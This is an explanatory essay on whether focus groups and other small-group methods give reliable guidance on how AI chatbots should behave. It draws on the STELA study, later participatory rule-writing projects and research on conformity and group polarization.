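# How reliable are focus groups and other small groups for deciding how AI should behave?

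## What is a focus group, and what would make its findings reliable?

A focus group is a moderated discussion, usually among 4 to 12 people, held to learn what they think about a topic or piece of material and why. The moderator might play a radio advertisement, pass round a draft leaflet or show a chatbot's answer to a user, and then ask what people make of it. Market researchers have worked this way since the 1950s. More recently, some AI developers have turned to small groups to ask how a model should behave. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used focus groups to find rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI has collected the views of members of the public on what its models should do. How far a developer can trust the results depends on how the method works and on what the developer wants to conclude from them.

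Focus groups are one form of elicitation, meaning any procedure for drawing out people's views, values or preferences. Krueger (2015), in *Overview of Focus Groups*, a chapter of a much-cited textbook, gives five to eight people as the typical size. In groups of more than a dozen, participants cannot find a chance to speak and start whispering to their neighbours. The researcher invites people who share something relevant to the topic, such as farming in the same watershed, because people disclose more to those who resemble them. The moderator asks open questions in a planned order, from general to specific, and does not press the group to vote or agree. Krueger calls for at least three groups per study so that the researcher can compare them.

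In an individual interview, a researcher questions one person, who has no other participants to agree with, contradict or imitate. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions, ideally a random sample of some population, and count the answers. A deliberative forum gives its members information and time to weigh a public question. In a deliberative poll, one well-known form, the organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the question in small groups with access to experts, and then survey them again.

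Unlike an individual interview, a focus group lets participants talk to one another, and its appeal is the candour this can produce. Kidd and Parshall (2000), in *Getting the Focus and the Group*, drew on many groups they had run for research on injuries at work. Their participants challenged one another's motives and actions so bluntly that, in the researchers' opinion, an interviewer who did the same would very likely alienate the interviewee. This candour does not necessarily mean that groups produce more or better ideas than the same number of people interviewed one by one, and the few experiments that Kidd and Parshall could find showed no such advantage.

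### Where the method came from

The focus group grew out of research on wartime radio. In 1941 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld was measuring how American audiences reacted to propaganda broadcasts. Groups of 10 to 20 listeners pressed a green button when they liked something and a red one when it annoyed or bored them, and a machine drew the running totals as curves. The curves showed when an audience turned against a programme but not why, so an assistant questioned the listeners afterwards. Lazarsfeld had brought along a fellow sociologist, Robert Merton, to watch. *Conducting focus groups in realist evaluation* (Manzano, 2022) quotes Merton's recollection that he thought the interviewer was paying too little attention to the particular reactions on the chart, and began passing Lazarsfeld notes about it. Merton demonstrated a looser style of questioning that same evening, which *Robert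 Merton and the History of Focus Groups* (Morgan, 2021) dates to 23 November 1941. He had learned this style in an earlier job interviewing homeless people in Boston. Patricia Kendall, Marjorie Fiske and Herta Herzog, who headed the department responsible for the button machine, did much of the work of developing it into a method.

Merton and Kendall set out the procedure in 1946. Everyone interviewed had been through the same concrete situation, such as hearing a particular broadcast. The investigators had already analysed the broadcast, formed hypotheses about which parts would have which effects, and written their questions to match. They used the interview to test those hypotheses and to find reactions nobody had predicted, which became new hypotheses. The programme's makers could then revise it and try again.

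In 1987, Merton insisted that the wartime team had used group interviews as "sources of new ideas and new hypotheses" and left it to later surveys to measure how many listeners shared a reaction. By then, market researchers had been using focus groups without follow-up surveys for decades, which Merton considered misuse. Morgan replies that the demand for a quantitative follow-up now looks old-fashioned, since social scientists accept that qualitative results can be valuable in their own right. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Morgan grants that Merton's worry was specifically about the extent and distribution of a reaction, and the later success of qualitative research has not given anyone a way to estimate these from a group of seven people.

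### What developers want to know

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI published the current version of its Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, but admits that they do not yet fully follow it.

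Developers write these documents differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on a model can override, from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefer to cultivate the model's judgment. Much of what an ordinary user would notice in either kind of document concerns the model's character or its refusals.

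Model character means the lasting traits and manner a model shows across conversations, such as warmth, candour or humility. These traits can conflict. OpenAI asked for warmth but also forbade lying, so it had to add that the model should be polite without telling white lies. Character can also change as a side effect of a rule about something else. Suppose Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Askell and colleagues fear it would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

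A refusal boundary is the line between requests a model answers and requests it declines, in whole or in part. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, presented one section as a complete account of the reasons a model should refuse. Some cases are easy. A model should not help a user build a bomb, and OpenAI holds that it should provide a business plan for a tobacco company without first making the user justify the venture. Many requests fall between these cases, and refusing them has drawbacks too. Askell and colleagues treat excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm.

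OpenAI asks the public how AI should behave because the question involves value judgments. A more intelligent model will do better at mathematics without extra rules, but intelligence does not settle how to trade one person's freedom against another's safety, and people will not all accept one answer. A public text of the rules gives people something definite to object to, and OpenAI reports having made many changes after public feedback. Focus groups also serve the more practical purposes that made them popular in marketing. Krueger recommends them for learning the words people use about a subject and for testing prototypes before an organisation spends heavily on them. The people who wrote a model's instructions know what they meant, so they are poor judges of how a reply sounds to a stranger.

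### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a study with new participants, moderators or analysts gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a study measures what it is said to measure. Suppose a host asks the guests at every dinner party whether they enjoyed the food, and they always say yes, even when the guests are different. Their answers are very reliable but have almost no validity as a measure of the cooking, though they might be a good measure of the guests' politeness.

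Focus groups can fail in both respects. They can be unreliable because a second moderator may run a different discussion from the same list of questions. Kidd and Parshall observe that inexperienced moderators cling to the list, which makes the session more like a meeting and leaves less room for spontaneous talk. A researcher cannot check the findings simply by calling the same people back, because the group will not behave as it did before, even if everyone comes. The analyst also has to interpret a recording in which several people talk at once, and may attribute one unusual member's opinion to the whole group.

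A focus group's findings may be invalid because participants go along with a confident speaker or keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Kidd and Parshall therefore want analysts to look for conformity and coercion before reporting what a group thinks. People also describe themselves as they would like to be seen. Krueger recounts a market research story in which shoppers told a focus group that quality mattered most when they bought food for their families, but the food in their pantries and freezers sometimes didn't match that claim. Researchers call what people say they want a stated preference, to distinguish it from what they choose and from what serves them in use. Surveys and interviews also collect stated preferences, so they share this weakness.

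Krueger answers the concern about social pressure by pointing out that people influence one another in life, so a group is a more natural setting than an interview. Kidd and Parshall add that the same pressures may decide whether people accept a new product. This argument is persuasive for a safety programme on a building site, where workmates watch each other, but less so for a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash in private may say something different about the answer in front of six strangers.

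### Existence, prevalence and decision

Whether a finding is good enough depends on how a developer plans to use it. In a hypothetical focus group, a moderator shows six parents a conversation in which a user asks how much of a common fever medicine to give a three-year-old. The chatbot declines to name a dose and suggests calling a doctor. One parent says, "It talked to me as if I'd done something wrong. I only wanted the number on the box."

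The developer could use this remark to support a claim of existence, meaning a claim that some people, however many, hold a view or have a reason for it. Here the claim would be that some parents hear this refusal as an accusation, and that one reason is that the information is already printed on the packet. The remark supports that claim well, and would still do so if the other five parents disagreed or a survey later found the reaction to be rare. The support would be weaker if the remark was recorded inaccurately or was insincere. Perhaps the speaker was echoing an earlier complaint, or had never given a child medicine and made up a plausible answer. The remark may be news to a developer who had thought of the refusal as merely cautious, and it gives them something to test.

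A claim of prevalence, such as "Most parents dislike this refusal," is about what share of a population holds a view. The remark is little evidence either way for such a claim. Suppose four of the six parents nod. If they were a random sample of all parents and had answered independently, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share who agree would run from about 22% to about 96%. But the researcher picked them for what they had in common, and they nodded after hearing someone else speak. One can conclude at most that the view is probably not extremely rare, since a reaction found in one parent in a thousand would turn up in a random group of six well under 1% of the time.

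Running more groups improves reliability less than one might hope. The Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a project in autumn 2024 describes nine online groups with a total of 44 American adults, chosen to include people without a degree, rural residents and conservatives. Pew wanted to identify the issues that mattered to them. Pew, which also runs large national surveys, says that the participants do not represent the country, and it does not report the results as numbers. It also proves little if no participant in such a study expresses a particular view. Even if the 44 had been a random sample, there would have been about a 64% chance that none of them held a view shared by one person in a hundred.

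Third, a developer may want a decision about what the model should do. Suppose a proper survey did find that four parents in five disliked the refusal. The developer could let the model give the dose, have it ask for the child's weight first, or keep the refusal and change the tone. The parent's remark is consistent with all three. To choose among them, the developer needs facts the group did not have, such as how often models get doses wrong and how often parents misread a box. The developer also needs a view about whose interests count, and the child, who bears the risk, was not in the room. That the majority's wish should settle the matter is a respectable principle about who should decide, but no number of remarks about fever medicine can establish it.

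Krueger says plainly that the sponsor decides after all the groups are over. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, are more suspicious of such arrangements in AI. They argue that technical talk of aligning models with values hides the political question of who may decide which behaviour is desirable. A focus group does not remove that suspicion, because the developer picks the participants and the material, and afterwards picks which remarks to act on. If the developer promised to adopt whatever a group recommended, the recommendation would bind because of the promise, and we would still need to know whether another group would have recommended the same.

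How reliable a focus group's findings need to be depends on the claim they support. One parent's complaint about the fever medicine shows that the complaint exists, even if a second set of groups never raises it. Its absence from the second set would, however, weaken the claim that researchers had found the main reasons parents have. Researchers often make this stronger claim alongside the first without distinguishing the two, and they usually support it by appealing to saturation, the point at which further interviews or groups add few or no new themes. A single remark may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a reply can give offence, but one who wants a full list of objections before rewriting a rule needs evidence that repeated groups agree.

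## What rules did small groups produce for a chatbot?

Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups about how a chatbot should answer people from four American communities. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) turned the 44 participants' remarks into 38 rules and compared them with rules that AI developers had written for their own models.

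The participants were women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers picked these communities partly because they have historically been marginalised in the United States and partly because it was feasible to recruit from them. Participants only had to say what they thought of a chatbot's replies. The researchers chose the replies and wrote the rules, so how trustworthy the rules are depends a good deal on how they did both.

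### From a remark to a rule

To give the groups something to discuss, the researchers hired experts on online abuse, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, to list the ways people demean each community. The lists included calling Latinos "illegals" and hinting that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene. A language model called Chinchilla then wrote conversations on these themes, playing both a user trying to provoke an offensive answer and a chatbot giving one. Most of the prompts asked for veiled or well-meaning slights because the researchers wanted borderline cases. They went through hundreds of conversations per theme until they had at least one they could use, discarding those that were plainly harmless or very toxic, and sometimes reworded the ones they kept. Each session received six to ten conversations.

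In one conversation shown to Southeast Asian participants, a user from a rural part of the region asks about a scholarship for a doctorate in computer science. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot changes its answer, saying that someone with that much industry experience is no longer underprivileged.

Before the session, each participant spent about half an hour rating the conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and writing down reasons. Four to six people then met by video for 90 minutes. A professional moderator asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again without seeing anyone else's rating. Each community had two groups, with different people in each. The moderator also asked the first group what the conversations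 had left out, and the researchers used the answers to help choose material for the second.

Participants objected to the chatbot's reply in the scholarship conversation. One thought the chatbot should have admitted that it was in no position to decide and sent the user to someone who was. Another said, "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat," since cost may decide whether a person goes on studying at all. Focus groups are good at finding objections like these, which a developer checking the reply only for insults might have missed.

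Two of the researchers took notes and afterwards sorted the remarks. They set aside comments on the session itself and praise for replies, and turned the complaints and the suggestions for better answers into provisional rules. For example, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean," the researchers wrote "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user."

The rule is a fair paraphrase of the remark, but it applies to every conversation the chatbot has, whereas the participant objected to a single reply. The same person might want a chatbot to be quite judgemental with a user who plans to drive home drunk. The researchers couldn't know, because nobody showed the group that case or asked the participants to propose rules themselves.

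The two researchers then compared their lists and kept even the rules that only one of them had found, so as to lose as little as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to record every objection that anyone raised. It also means that readers of the list cannot tell whether a rule rests on one remark or twenty.

Next they merged rules on the same topic from different groups. The Latino groups produced "Chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences," the women's groups produced "Chatbot should not make too many assumptions of user or wants of user," and the Southeast Asian groups produced "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences." The merged rule forbids the chatbot from assuming any qualities about the user, such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has stated them.

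Most of the rewording is harmless, but the merged rule omits the words "too many". Followed to the letter, it would stop a chatbot from inferring that someone who writes in Spanish reads Spanish, or that someone asking about a dose for a three-year-old is looking after a child. The original wording allows both inferences. The women might have accepted the stricter rule. Outside experts checked the rules for clarity and for faithfulness to the participants' original statements, but only the participants could have said whether the change was acceptable to them.

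A second set of reviewers checked the whole list for conflicts with the law, human rights and good safety practice. Bergman and colleagues left this feedback out of the published rules because these reviewers were not meant to defer to the participants. The researchers do report that the consultations revealed some tension between what the communities wanted and these standards.

### The comparison with developers' rules

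The researchers compared their 38 rules with three lists that developers had published: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's own experimental chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of each list's category labels. STELA's 38 rules, for example, had 47 labels.

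| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Formal | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Deferential | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

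Bergman and colleagues conclude that developers and communities emphasise different things. The developers wrote mostly about preventing harm. Anthropic and DeepMind also wrote about honesty, including that a chatbot should not pretend to be human. The participants wanted balanced answers with sources, context and some admission of doubt. When the African American groups discussed a reply that blamed the digital divide for the shortage of black people in technology, one participant called it "partly correct" but said it ignored that states give black schools worse services.

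The gap between 21% and 0% on impartiality comes partly from how the researchers labelled similar ideas. One of STELA's rules is that a chatbot should not show prejudice for or against people because of their race, culture or religion, and the researchers labelled it Impartial. Anthropic's list also covered discrimination, but there the researchers counted freedom from discrimination as a human right and labelled it Rights-respecting.

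Merging the rules, so that a concern raised in all four communities counts only once in the final list, has little effect on the shares of Impartial and Harmless rules. If we use the researchers' figures to count a rule once for each community that produced it, there are 99 labels, of which 18 (18%) are Impartial and 8 (8%) are Harmless. A harder problem is that a share of rules is a poor measure of how much anyone cares. A single rule against helping someone make a weapon may matter more to its author than nine rules about tone.

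All three developer lists are out of date. Anthropic has replaced its 57 rules with its current constitution, and the comparison did not include OpenAI's Model Spec. The table therefore can't show whether developers neglect impartiality today.

### How the material shaped the rules

The researchers left out very toxic conversations for two good reasons. They did not want to upset people needlessly, and borderline cases give a group more to discuss. But people who never see a plainly dangerous reply are less likely to ask for a rule against one. Even if the participants worried about harm as much as the developers did, this selection would have lowered the share of Harmless rules, so the 11% is weak evidence that their priorities differed.

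The same caution applies to topics that never came up. No group raised existential risk or human rights such as privacy, and Bergman and colleagues count this among the differences between the communities and the developers. The omission is more likely to reflect what the groups were asked to discuss than bad luck in who was recruited. If one person in ten tended to bring up privacy in any discussion of chatbots, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of 44 independent people did so. But a conversation about the wage gap gives nobody a reason to mention privacy, and the moderator's duties included keeping people on topic. Participants were asked what was missing, but the question concerned themes missing from these samples, which were all about demeaning speech.

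Some of the positive findings may also stem from the researchers' prompts. Several prompts told Chinchilla to cite "statistics that suggest" something unflattering about a community, or to weigh the community's pros and cons. A participant who then complains that the chatbot should have backed up its claim with a figure from the internet is making a reasonable point, but is partly reacting to how the researchers prompted the model. Similar problems occur when people collect data for AI. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) cites earlier work on how the examples in an instruction sheet become prototypes for the people who follow it.

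Differences between the four communities are even harder to interpret, because each community discussed conversations about itself. Only the Latino participants asked that a chatbot avoid the term "illegal aliens", but an expert had already put "illegals" on the list of themes for Latinos. Helpfulness accounted for 27% of the labels for the Southeast Asian groups and 10% for the women's groups, but the Southeast Asian participants had discussed a request for practical advice about a scholarship, while the women had discussed a question about why men earn more. To separate the effect of the community from the effect of the conversations, the researchers would have had to show every community at least some of the same conversations.

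The counts are also small, with 21 to 30 labels for each community's rules, so one rule more or less changes a share by three to five percentage points. Bergman and colleagues write that the African American groups produced more rules on helpfulness than the others, but in their table those groups rank third of four by share.

The rules that all four communities produced are better supported. Participants in each community wanted a chatbot to give accurate information with citations, avoid harmful stereotypes, keep its opinions to itself and make no assumptions about the user. These wishes came up in every community even though the people and the conversations differed. This is the study's best evidence that a theme would come up again with different participants, although the results were not fully independent, because one model wrote all the conversations and the same two researchers extracted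 all the rules.

Every participant rated each conversation before and after the discussion. Changes in the ratings could have helped show how far the discussion changed people's minds and whether it brought a group closer together, but the article itself does not report them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rules reflect views people already held or views they picked up from one another. Even with the ratings, answering that question would require a comparison group that rated the conversations twice without discussing them.

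Bergman and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They do not call the process fully deliberative, since nobody asked the groups to reach agreement, or fully participatory, since participants neither used the chatbot nor controlled the material. They expect gaps in the rules because the groups were small and the conversations were preselected. Some rules conflict, as when a chatbot could be more helpful only by risking harm, and the researchers did not rank them. Others would be hard to apply. Under one rule, a chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues and say clearly when the facts strongly favour one side, so whoever applies it has to know which side that is. The researchers also did not find out whether a model that followed the rules would do less harm.

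They defend their small numbers by saying that they wanted depth, while quantitative researchers want results that replicate statistically. If someone repeated the study, they say, the exact opinions might vary, but other researchers could confirm or complicate the main themes. This is a good defence of the remark about discouraging someone from applying, which only has to show that such a view exists. It works less well for the percentages, because readers may take them to describe African Americans or women in general. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, makes the broader objection that a subsample cannot represent the beliefs of a whole community. Its researchers had between six and nine people for each slur and limited their claims accordingly.

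### Later versions of the method

Several later projects changed the parts of STELA that look weakest. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wanted to stop researchers from steering participants by choosing the conversations, so they set up a chatbot as a history tutor and let people ask it whatever they liked. Eleven students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chatted with it about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and 15 professionals in India chatted with it about colonial rule and Kashmir. Participants used their own words to label the values they saw in the replies. Six of the students and 12 of the professionals then met, in separate groups, to agree on the qualities that mattered most in a tutor.

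The students settled on six qualities and the professionals on eleven. Both lists include naming sources, presenting more than one perspective on events, and showing some empathy. Bergman and colleagues had also found that people wanted sources. These participants chose their own topics, so it is less likely that STELA's conversations created that wish. However, participants may have thought of sources because the chatbot was a history tutor, and neither group was meant to represent a wider population. The researchers also influenced the results. Participants started with labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and moved to labels about values only after the researchers improved the training.

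*Community Models*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a drawback of letting people start from nothing. CIP, which works to give the public more say over AI, had three communities write principles for a chatbot by proposing statements and voting on them online, without focus groups. People tended to offer abstract values first. They easily agreed that a chatbot should be fair, but found it much harder to say what a fair reply would look like. CIP now advises starting with specific cases in which existing models fail, which is close to what Bergman and colleagues did.

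One of the same project's three groups centred on people re-entering society after long prison terms. One of their principles was that the chatbot should always put a lawyer's advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. Group members also knew that a therapist employed by a parole department can pass on what a client says, so the standard suggestion to talk to a therapist may put them at risk. CIP thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed such needs, which is easy to believe.

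Researchers can get some of both benefits by asking an open question before showing participants any prepared material. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants drew up a wish list of chatbot behaviours before the researchers showed them a prepared list of problematic ones. If the STELA groups had begun with a similar open question, the absence of privacy from their rules would have been better evidence of the participants' priorities.

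In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), other researchers automate much of the work of turning remarks into rules, which two people did by hand for STELA. Their method summarises the reasons people give into candidate principles, then scores each one by how well it predicts those people's preferences or by how close it lies to the centre of all the statements. This would be easier to repeat than two researchers' reading of their notes. But scoring by closeness to the centre favours what many people say, so the point about parole therapists might well have scored badly.

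*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the drafters of a constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Such marks would have been useful in STELA, because a developer can't tell from its 38 rules who in the groups disagreed. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for models instead of a set of rules. The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations, then paid 15 chatbot users to write health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and to judge the answers. The test is closer than rules are to what people actually ask, but the developer still has to work out what a failing model should do differently.

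None of these projects showed STELA's conversations to new participants. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) changed STELA's procedure the most, by having participants write the rules themselves. Working in eight groups of two to four, 22 professionals in mental health and law drafted rules in a shared document and could immediately see how a model behaved under them. This addressed a complaint the researchers had heard earlier, while watching nine mental health experts write rules for OpenAI over 15 weeks with no model to test them on. One of those experts had warned that a rule that sounds good may have unforeseen consequences, which STELA's participants also had no chance to discover.

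Some of the new rules were specific. For example, one group of lawyers wanted a chatbot to tell users what they can do and to leave what they should do to a lawyer. Feng and colleagues judged that 52% of the statements written with their software, and 18% of those written with a plainer editor, were new relative to OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and an earlier set of principles from legal experts. New rules are not necessarily better, and when groups rated each other's work, they liked both kinds equally. Some of the novelty also came from a language model in the software, which suggested rules to the participants, who accepted every suggestion.

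Feng and colleagues concede that different example conversations could have led to different rules, so having participants write the rules did not remove the influence of the examples. They also noticed that participants tended to agree with their group and rarely challenged one another, perhaps to seem diplomatic in front of new colleagues. A whole group may therefore have endorsed a rule that only one member firmly supported, while the other two agreed out of politeness.

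## How does talking in a group change what people say?

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put one student at a time in a group and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The student spoke after nearly all of them. People who do this task alone almost never get it wrong, but Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of the rounds in which the group was wrong.

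Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 versions of Asch's experiment, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. They found an average error rate of 29%, or 25% in the versions that followed his method most closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put the group before the individual. In the American experiments, people also conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart. That is a bad sign for focus groups about chatbots, because it is much harder to judge whether a reply sounds condescending than which line is longer.

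Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again in 2021 with 210 participants at the University of Bern, and got an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each right answer, the rate fell to 25%. They then asked the same people five political questions. Asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes when the rest of the group said yes, and 29% said yes when the rest said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Nobody answered without a group, so the gap combines the effects of group pressure in both directions, and pressure in one direction presumably had a smaller effect. Franzen and Mader suspect that their participants had rarely thought about these questions, which is probably also true of most people whom a developer asks about refusals.

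Every participant in the experiments Bond and Smith collected faced a unanimous majority, whereas focus groups usually contain some disagreement. Asch found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut errors by about three quarters, and that three opponents were enough to produce most of the effect. The danger of conformity is therefore greatest when the first three speakers agree, which can easily happen in a group of five.

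### Changed minds and changed words

Someone who gives way in a discussion may have been persuaded, or may only want to avoid an argument. Asch's participants reported both. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022) recounts that most of those who yielded admitted doing so deliberately. Some had decided that their own eyesight was at fault, and others were afraid of being judged. If the other parents in the fever-medicine group start to agree with the first one's complaint and mean it, the developer has learned that the complaint persuades people, but if they are only being polite, the developer has learned almost nothing about the chatbot.

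*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) added a secret ballot to separate the two. The experiment took place at Pennsylvania State University, which had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after police arrested one of his former assistants for sexually abusing children. Each real participant joined a group with two to four trained actors, first said whether the university had been right to fire Paterno, and then spent at least half an hour hearing the actors argue the opposite. Everyone then wrote down their opinion anonymously.

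On the ballot, 38% of participants had changed sides, compared with 8% of a control group who read the same arguments but did not discuss them. Mallinson and Hatemi also had coders watch videos of the sessions to see who had changed sides aloud. They report that 33% changed both aloud and on the ballot, 10% only aloud and 10% only on the ballot. One man told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to say so in front of them.

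These percentages are rough because only 34 people took part in the discussions, so 10% is about three people. The breakdown also implies that 43% changed on the ballot, which doesn't match the other figure of 38%. But about three quarters of those who gave way aloud also changed their vote. If that is typical, a secret ballot after a focus group will reveal some insincere agreement, but most of the discussion's influence will remain in the votes.

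Some of that influence may last. Sarközi and colleagues had people in Leipzig rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. In the laboratory, participants gave their opinion again by computer and received comments on it from two anonymous group members, whom the researchers had invented. Private ratings collected up to two weeks later still showed an effect. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, one supportive comment and one critical comment together had more effect than two of the same kind. Opinions also moved a good deal for reasons the experiment could not explain, so before-and-after ratings such as those in STELA are weak evidence of influence without a comparison group.

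### Moving further in the same direction

Discussion can also move the majority. People who already lean one way often lean further after talking to others who share their view, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students became more favourable towards President de Gaulle and more unfavourable towards Americans after discussing them in groups that already held those attitudes.

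One explanation for attitudes becoming more extreme in groups is that when most members lean the same way, most of the new arguments they hear will favour that side. Another is that people compare themselves with the others and don't want to seem lukewarm. Brauer et al. (1995) found a third cause: people's attitudes become more extreme when they express them repeatedly, and more so when other members repeat and endorse what they said. A moderator who asks each person in turn to explain a rating, and then invites the rest to respond, makes this effect more likely.

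Sussman, Burton and colleagues (1991), in *Use of Focus Groups In Developing an Adolescent Tobacco Use Cessation Program*, looked for polarization in actual focus groups. High school students in California and Illinois met in 31 groups to think of ways to attract young tobacco users to a clinic for quitting. Questionnaires filled in before and after showed that the students came to think their own ideas were more likely to work. They also became more likely to say they would join such a clinic themselves if they used tobacco. This held across school years, regions and types of idea, and for both users and non-users. However, the discussions produced few new kinds of idea.

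It isn't clear how much of the increase came from persuasion, since students might also like an idea more after spending an hour on it alone. Either way, a developer who asks a group to invent rules for a chatbot and then rate them should expect the ratings to be too high. Groups polarize less consistently when participants disagree at the start and receive balanced information, as in deliberative polls.

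### Loud voices and private knowledge

Groups are often swayed by whoever talks most, though this seems to depend on the group's size. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, compared groups of five and ten. In the groups of five, people talked back and forth and were influenced most by those they had exchanged remarks with. In the groups of ten, people gave something closer to a series of speeches, and the dominant speaker had the most influence. Fay and colleagues attribute this to people speaking differently to audiences of different sizes. Many focus groups have six to nine members, and the experiment does not show at what size the change occurs.

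Social status can affect who dominates a group. *Toward a Social Psychological Programme for Improving Focus Group Methods* (Bischoping and Dykema, 1999), a review of research on small groups, describes a 1965 experiment in which registered voters listened to a recorded trial and deliberated as mock juries. Men and people in higher-status jobs spoke up more, and the other jurors thought them more helpful in reaching the verdict. Two later studies found that socioeconomic status did not affect how much people took part. A moderator therefore can't rely on job titles to predict who will take over, and even among people of similar status, some members soon come to lead and others to follow.

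Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If all six members of a group know the fact, there is an 88% chance that it will come up, but if only one does, the chance is 30%. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how this affects decisions. They gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom they had designed to be the best. When every member read all the facts, most groups chose that candidate. But when the researchers divided the candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw only some of them, most groups chose someone else, even though the members together had all the information they needed.

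Something similar seems to happen in focus groups, though they usually don't have to choose anything. For *Individual versus group interviews*, Robinson ran ten focus groups of eight people and 40 individual interviews about fast food and the environment. A trade association for qualitative researchers funded the study. Robinson called a point common if it came up in at least 15% of the interviews and personal if it came up in fewer. The groups and the interviews produced the same number of common points. But in the groups, unlike in the interviews, people raised common points early and discussed them at length, while personal points came up late and got little time.

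Robinson counts this as an advantage of groups, because the moderator can hear straight away which opinions people share. That helps if the developer wants to know about shared opinions. But some people warned CIP that a parole department's therapist might pass on what a client says, and most participants in an ordinary focus group would not know that. In an hour's discussion, such a warning could easily come in the last few minutes, when the moderator is trying to finish.

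### Speaking to the moderator

Participants also want to seem sensible and decent to the moderator, especially if the moderator has more power or belongs to a different social group. Bischoping and Dykema cite research in which African Americans tended to go along with white interviewers. Robinson's participants were just as anxious and just as worried about being judged in groups as in interviews, although market researchers often assume that a group relieves this pressure because nobody is alone with the interviewer. But they were discussing fast food, which is an easy subject, so we can't tell from this what happens when people talk about illness, debt or the private things they ask a chatbot.

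The usual advice for sensitive topics is to use interviews. ETR, an American health education organisation, advises against using focus groups to collect very sensitive or personal information. At first sight, the results of a large randomised experiment contradict this advice.

### Experiments with focus groups

Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, recruited 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to talk about health and how they sought care. They randomly assigned 310 to 40 focus groups and the other 40 men to individual interviews. The same white woman asked the same 13 questions in every session. The researchers compared how many different health problems the men listed when asked which were most common in their community, and how often they volunteered sensitive information about themselves.

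| | 40 focus groups (310 men) | 40 interviews (40 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Different health problems listed | 32 | 31 |
| New problems per session | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New problems per man | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Times mental illness came up unprompted | 15 | 6 |

The groups and the interviews produced almost the same list. In FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a colleague of the researchers concludes that focus groups are an inefficient way to collect a long list. That is right if participants are hard to recruit. But a developer who can recruit people easily and has only one good moderator might care more about the number of sessions, and by that measure the two methods did equally well.

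All ten sensitive topics the researchers identified came up more often in the groups than in the interviews, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Two came up only in the groups. FHI 360 suggests that one man's disclosure may have made it easier for others to speak openly, and that being among other black men may have made it easier to talk in front of a white woman.

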